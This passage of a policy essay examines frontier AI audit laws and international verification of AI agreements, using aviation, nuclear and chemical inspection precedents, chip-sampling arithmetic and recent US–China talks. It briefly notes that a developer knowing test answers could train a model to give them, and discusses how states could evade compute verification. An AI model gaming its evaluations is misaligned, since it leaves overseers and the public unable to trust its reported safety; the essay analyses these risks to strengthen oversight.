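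Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the chances of a stricter bill, but Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. At a conference in early December, neither a Republican legislator from Utah nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, the firmest American deadline is the Illinois audit, which is more than a year away.

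### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents argue that compulsory audits would burden small companies, freeze bad standards into law and protect the companies that are already ahead.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, told the conference that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association projects from its own assumptions. The estimate covers every kind of state AI law, so it is almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a dozen developers.

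The thresholds largely address the objection that frontier audits cost too much. An AAL-2 audit would cost roughly $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered in Illinois and about 0.3% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just qualified as large under the federal bill. Staff time and separate forms for three states would add to this, but neither is likely to ruin a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI.

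The objection about standards is stronger. Schruers wants lawmakers to decide what an audit would measure before they require one, which is reasonable because evaluators still have no common rules. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it avoids writing technical standards into law. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for instead licensing organisations to judge each developer's plan. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods over time.

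Licensing makes the law more flexible, but as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, the government would still have to tell a good verifier from a bad one. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for this, which is very short for a new office. Illinois gives everyone until 2028. A sensible compromise would be to require audits now of what auditors can already check, such as computing records and whether a company followed its own release procedure, and to add judgements about adequacy as methods improve. Complete standards could take many years, and auditors will learn little about what works if they can't do any audits in the meantime.

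Some evidence supports the fear that rules would protect incumbents. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. Large companies may welcome such rules because they can afford them more easily than their challengers can.

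But these laws exempt most challengers and place the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The greater danger is probably that incumbents will shape the audits to fit what they already do. An audit of whether a developer followed its own plan puts little burden on a company that already has a plan and a team to carry it out. Legislators could reduce this danger by asking evaluators, smaller developers and critics what the audits should test, and by denying the largest developers a veto over who conducts them.

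### Can a developer escape by moving?

Leaving Illinois would not help a developer much. These laws apply mainly based on where a company's models and customers are, rather than where it has its headquarters, and no leading developer would give up a large American market to avoid an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three. That is true of the duties the three states share. Only Illinois requires an audit, but that audit will cover largely the same models and procedures that the developer uses everywhere else.

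EU law likewise covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Companies can respond by keeping a product out, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This protects Europeans from harms that come from using the product, but the developer can keep training it, and Europeans would still suffer from a worldwide cyberattack or a faster AI race.

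Punishing a company with no presence in the country is harder. European privacy authorities have imposed fines of tens of millions of euros on Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it, and it has no office in Europe from which the authorities could collect the fines. A foreign developer without offices, customers or assets in a country could ignore an audit order in the same way.

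Companies that give their model weights away are a particular problem, because people can download a model in places where its developer sells nothing. Some capable models also fall below the computing thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one. The EU can still designate a model below its threshold if it judges the model capable enough. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power each year.

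A country can put pressure on foreign developers through companies it can regulate, for example by requiring cloud providers and large businesses to run only models with a current certificate. This would affect developers that want customers in that country, but would do little about a developer whose main customer is its own government.

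## Certification and verification between states

A hospital that relies on Tarn's certificate can usually assume that Northmoor's government would punish anyone who faked it, but a rival government has to consider that Northmoor's government might itself be cheating. That government could order Northmoor to train a military model in secret, forbid the auditors to mention it and supply false electricity records. The certifier, the accreditor and the regulator all operate under its laws, so their assurances would do little to convince the rival.

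The defence ministry also worries about laboratories that never applied for a certificate. If a certificate is wrong, the hospital may face a lawsuit, but a state that held back a military project because it trusted the certificate could fall years behind its rivals.

Researchers have worked out two designs for certification and verification between states. In one, an international body certifies each country's regulatory system, and its members restrict trade with countries that fail. In the other, states agree on limits to AI development and check that each state complies, assuming that some will try to cheat.

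### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to examine whether a country has adopted agreed safety rules and is able to enforce them. In their sketch, each country would license:

- models trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing
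- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed projects

Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a threshold, but expected governments to adjust the figure over time. It is a tenth of the EU's present threshold and would now cover a great many models.

Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country chips. If Northmoor's country lost its certificate, a carmaker that had used Tarn to design its brakes might no longer be able to sell its cars in member countries, so it would have a strong reason to switch to Eastlake or complain to Northmoor's government.

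Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an international agreement normally takes a new political decision, and each government would rather another one bore the cost. With the bans already in law, punishment would be automatic unless a government changed its law. Such an agreement would be harder to launch, however, and if one very large market left, others might follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in a shorter paper, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major countries could start the scheme and that their trade policies would draw in the rest.

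The IAIO would normally leave company inspections to national regulators, because foreign inspectors who saw enough of Northmoor to judge its safety would probably also learn how it trains its models. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have similarly used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to discover technological secrets. Small countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect their companies.

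### How well aviation's audits of states work

The proposal borrows most from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits governments, not airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the audits of 2022 to 2024 used a list of 790 questions, such as whether a country's inspectors have proper training. Each country has to supply evidence for every answer, and its score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 countries.

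The average score for the 159 countries audited under the current system rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. But countries scored only 57% on resolving safety problems they had found, up just two points in ten years, compared with 78% on having adequate aviation laws and 63% on supervising licence holders. A government can pass a law fairly quickly, but enforcing it takes money, trained staff and a willingness to ground airlines. An AI body that gave equal weight to laws and enforcement could easily certify countries that had little more than the laws. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it grades countries on 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.

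A country's audit score can also fall. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits and found that scores rose in 50 pairs, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15 points. A country's certificate would therefore need an expiry date, as a model's does.

Poor results matter because other governments act on them. The United States runs its own checks, and the FAA can bar a country's airlines from operating there if it finds that the country's supervision of them falls short of ICAO's standards. At the start of 2011 the FAA rated 22 of the 102 countries it had audited as falling short, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Barbagallo, an FAA official, said the agency gives each country the questions and answers beforehand, and the country only has to prove that it has applied the standards for a long time. Sharing the answers works because years of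 inspection records are hard to fake quickly. It would not work for tests of an AI model, because a developer that knew the answers could train the model to give them.

ICAO credits its audits, along with better technology and other measures, with helping to reduce fatal accidents. It cites a chart comparing actual accidents since 1999 with the number that would have happened if the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued. Anything that made flying safer would have widened the difference between the two, so the chart can't show how much the audits contributed. The audits also did not stop the FAA from certifying the 737 MAX.

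Every government wants foreign aircraft to arrive safely, which gives aviation audits an advantage that AI audits would lack. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less compatible interests in AI, and that some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' best companies. Software is also much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

The proposal's largest gap is that it deliberately leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Trager and colleagues exclude it because they expect arms control to be slower and more difficult, and think civilian rules could serve as a trial for it. Certifying countries could therefore reassure Northmoor that Eastlake, in another country, faces rules as strict as its own, but not reassure Northmoor's government about what Eastlake's government was doing on a military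 base.

### Checking a state that may be cheating

The second design starts from that suspicion. Ben Harack and Robert Trager, who worked on the IAIO proposal, also led *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* treats the ability to check compliance as a factor that can decide whether an agreement is politically possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe the tools in most detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. One such rule might bar states from widely deploying a frontier model before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

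Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a state declares and looking for what it doesn't. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training run the state described and that it passes the required tests. To find undeclared computing, they have to account for all the chip time in known data centres and search for undisclosed data centres.

Even if an audit at AAL-4, the highest of the four assurance levels, confirmed that Northmoor had kept to an agreed limit, somebody else in the country could have broken it. A treaty would therefore need AAL-4 evidence from every large declared site, as well as a search for undeclared ones.

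Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to gather the evidence:

| Tool | What it could reveal | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, data and code a chip used | Some versions are already common, but none that rival states could fully trust | A state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
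| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Existing chips could use them, but the strongest versions need new hardware | Both sides must trust the device |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work explains all the computing | Unsolved technical problems remain | A state could disguise one job as another |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Nearly ready | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
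| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | In use already | A state can't easily show others its evidence |

Satellite photographs and public records could supplement all six verification approaches. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible workaround for every problem they identified. But nobody has yet built many of the devices involved or seriously tested them against attack, and until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably evade the technical approaches.

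The late-2027 target for AAL-4 looks too early for verification between states. Engineers would first have to design secure chips that both sides could inspect, manufacturers would then have to adopt the designs, and older chips would remain in use for years. Devices that attach to existing chips could arrive sooner, so research money is better spent on them now.

The tools that rely on people are available sooner but are harder to judge. If a secret training run needed 100 people and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. In a dictatorship those chances aren't independent, because the same threat deters everyone.

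States also have to choose a limit that inspectors can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a limit on the computing power used for training. It suggests that states might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, but AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that. It also points out that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. That would leave China with the same reasons for mistrust and give it more reason to build its own chips.

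### One forbidden run among a million chips

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A state that wants to finish such a run in 90 days has about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 of 2022 manages in practice, the state needs

10²⁶ / (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If these are among a million chips the state has declared, they make up 3.2% of the total. Inspectors who pick n chips at random miss all of them with probability (1 − 0.032)ⁿ. For n = 93 this is just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that took part.

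The calculation depends on inspectors being able to tell what a chip did, perhaps weeks earlier. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would regularly save a hash of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the hashes on the chips they picked, and the owner would have to produce records of a training run that produced exactly those weights. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the owner claimed that a chip had been training a small weather model, but repeating the work did not reproduce the hash, inspectors would know the claim was false.

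The state could spread the run out by using 8,000 chips for a year. One round of 93 inspections would then have only a 53% chance of finding it, but inspectors could return every 90 days, and four rounds would bring the chance back to 95%. A lower limit would take more inspections to enforce, because a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 chips. A 95% chance of finding one that size would take more than 900 inspections.

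Hidden chips do far more damage to the scheme:

| Where the 32,000 chips are | Chance that 93 inspections find the run |
|---|---|
| All among the declared million | 95% |
| Half declared, half hidden | 78% |
| One-tenth declared, the rest hidden | 26% |
| All hidden | 0% |

In the last row, inspecting all million declared chips would still find nothing. Shavit therefore combined inspections with tracking chips from the factory onwards. The tracking has to be very accurate, because if the records for a million chips were wrong by just 3%, 30,000 chips could be missing, almost enough for the forbidden run. Tracking is easier because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But if a state has its own chip factories, inspectors also need access to those factories' records and have to trust that the records are accurate.

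Running a hidden data centre with 32,000 H100s would be hard but not impossible. With cooling, the chips would use about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the power lines and cooling equipment, but a state could put the chips inside an existing factory or divide them among ten sites.

Accidental faults would also complicate the inspections. If 1% of compliant chips had unreadable logs, a sample of 93 would contain at least one such chip 61% of the time. The treaty would have to specify a response, such as inspecting every neighbouring chip within a day. Otherwise the two sides would disagree about whether the unreadable log was a fault or a sign of cheating, and the inspections would increase mistrust.

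### Iraq and the nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors accounted for all the uranium Iraq had declared but missed its undeclared sites. Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the declared uranium. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching other uranium with giant electromagnets, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Thousands of people worked on the programme, and it stayed secret for most of the 1980s.

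The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Even then Iraqi officials hid equipment, and soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away.

The IAEA then changed its methods. It reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites and used more satellite images and intelligence from member states. It began wiping surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment from years earlier. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country declares much more, including its uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit other places, generally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site.

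About 140 countries have brought the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol into force. South Korea did so in 2004, and soon afterwards admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. This is some evidence that broader reporting duties lead states to disclose more, though the experiments were minor and South Korea was cooperative.

Verification is harder when states conceal their facilities. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly exposed the enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. In 2007 Israel bombed an undeclared building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a reactor. Intelligence agencies and exiles found these sites before the inspectors did, which supports Baker and colleagues' decision to include national intelligence among their verification tools.

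Finding a violation does not end it. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) both leave how to respond to violations of an AI agreement to further research. That is a large omission, because no regulator can revoke a licence when a state violates an agreement, as one can when a developer fails an audit.

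Inspectors can also be right and not be believed. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and later found that he was right. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so its truthful statements were hard to believe, and it had secretly destroyed many of its other banned weapons without keeping good records. States that sign an AI agreement should start keeping tamper-evident records on the first day, because they can't create convincing ones later.

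### Inspecting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear treaty because it bans the weapons for every member, including the great powers. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, which suggests that large private industries can operate under international inspection.

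The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2017 sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. In 2025, after that government fell, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, many times the number Syria had declared.

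For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory at short notice. As of 2025, no member had done so. A government that demands one makes a public accusation, may have to reveal intelligence, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. If an AI treaty relied on challenge inspections, states might never request them. Random inspections avoid this problem because they don't involve an accusation, but they can only cover sites that inspectors know about. A partial remedy would be to let each state request a fixed number of inspections a year, at sites of its choice and without alleging a violation, so that requests would be routine.

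### When inspection reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) attributes the shortage of agreements to the risks of inspection. An agreement needs enough inspection to show each state that the other is complying, but the same inspection may expose a state's weaknesses and make it easier to attack or overtake. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

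Suppose a limit on AI training is worth 5 units to each of two states. Inspections that catch 60% of violations would satisfy the inspecting state, but they would expose secrets worth 6 units to the inspected state, so it refuses. Lighter inspections would expose secrets worth only 4 units, but they would catch 40% of violations, which is too few for the inspecting state. If a new device halved the exposure from the deeper inspections to 3 units, both states could sign.

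Coe and Vaynman find the problem in Iraq after 1991, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these three cases account for almost 40% of all military build-up over the past two centuries. Iraq had reason for its fears, since American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. But Coe and Vaynman chose the three cases themselves, so the cases can only illustrate their theory. Some agreements have also overcome the problem. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched.

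Agreements on AI look difficult to verify. Missiles are useful only as weapons, so inspectors can count them without learning much about the rest of the economy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that agreements are harder to design when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses, and when the technology is spread through both the armed forces and the economy. The chips that run Tarn for hospitals could be training a targeting system a day later. Inspectors may have to examine data and code that Northmoor keeps secret to tell how the chips are being used.

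Engineers reply that the inspector doesn't have to see the secrets. OPCW inspectors, for example, can set their analysing equipment to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention, so a factory's other recipes stay private. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Devices that both sides have examined would collect data from the chips, and sealed computers would analyse the data and release only a conclusion, such as that the declared work explains everything the chips did. They would also limit inspections to projects with thousands of chips, which would exempt most companies and universities.

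These measures reduce what inspection exposes but don't eliminate it. A sealed computer can hide how Northmoor trains Tarn, but inspectors still have to know where the chips are, and that information would help anyone planning to sabotage them. This may matter little for the largest data centres, which satellites can already see. It matters much more for military sites, which a state might refuse to declare for reasons unrelated to forbidden training. One side could also plant hidden weaknesses in the devices. If a chip can be switched off remotely when its owner breaks the rules, whoever controls that feature could use it as a weapon. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such use.

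Coe and Vaynman's argument also gives a reason to fund better inspection tools before anyone has promised to use them. If an agreement is impossible because inspections expose too much, tools that expose less might create the political will that governments often say they need before they develop verification.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' accounts. The American account uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese account uses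 "AI".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help with either design, because states can't certify each other's regulators or verify a limit until they agree on what a test should measure. Neither side would have to admit an inspector to take part.

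Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

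The new promise of human control addresses one of the most dangerous kinds of structural risk, a crisis that escalates faster than people can think, but it is nearly impossible to verify. A foreign inspector could see a button for human approval, and the state could remove it with a software update that evening. An officer who approved a computer's recommendation every four seconds would also satisfy the promise's wording. Each side will probably keep the promise as long as it thinks human control is in its own interest. That is plausible for the decision to start a war, but less so once a war has begun.

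At the same summit, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The IAIO would very probably count as globalist regulation, but a verified agreement between two states might not, because neither would have to accept the authority of an international body.

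Rivalry over chips also affects what inspectors could check. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit, and that Chinese ministries objected. Bessent noted that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. American sales records cannot help to count the chips China makes itself, so US restrictions may slow China's AI while making a future limit on it harder to verify. Baker and colleagues see a possible bargain in which the United States would sell more chips abroad if it could check how buyers used them.

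Other governments have proposed going further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A group of that size could start something like the IAIO without waiting for the United States or China, because access to the European market is valuable. But its members would have to be willing to refuse goods made with American or Chinese AI, which at present would mean refusing a large share of what their own companies use.

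A smaller group followed in November with a declaration, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which concedes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the governments and promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories also want a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global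 News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have announced so far would let either country check the other's promises. As a first step much smaller than a treaty, each country could put network taps and sensors in one data centre that runs only published models, and invite the other's engineers to try to defeat these devices. Little would be at risk, since anyone can already download the models, and both governments would learn which devices work before they needed to rely on them.
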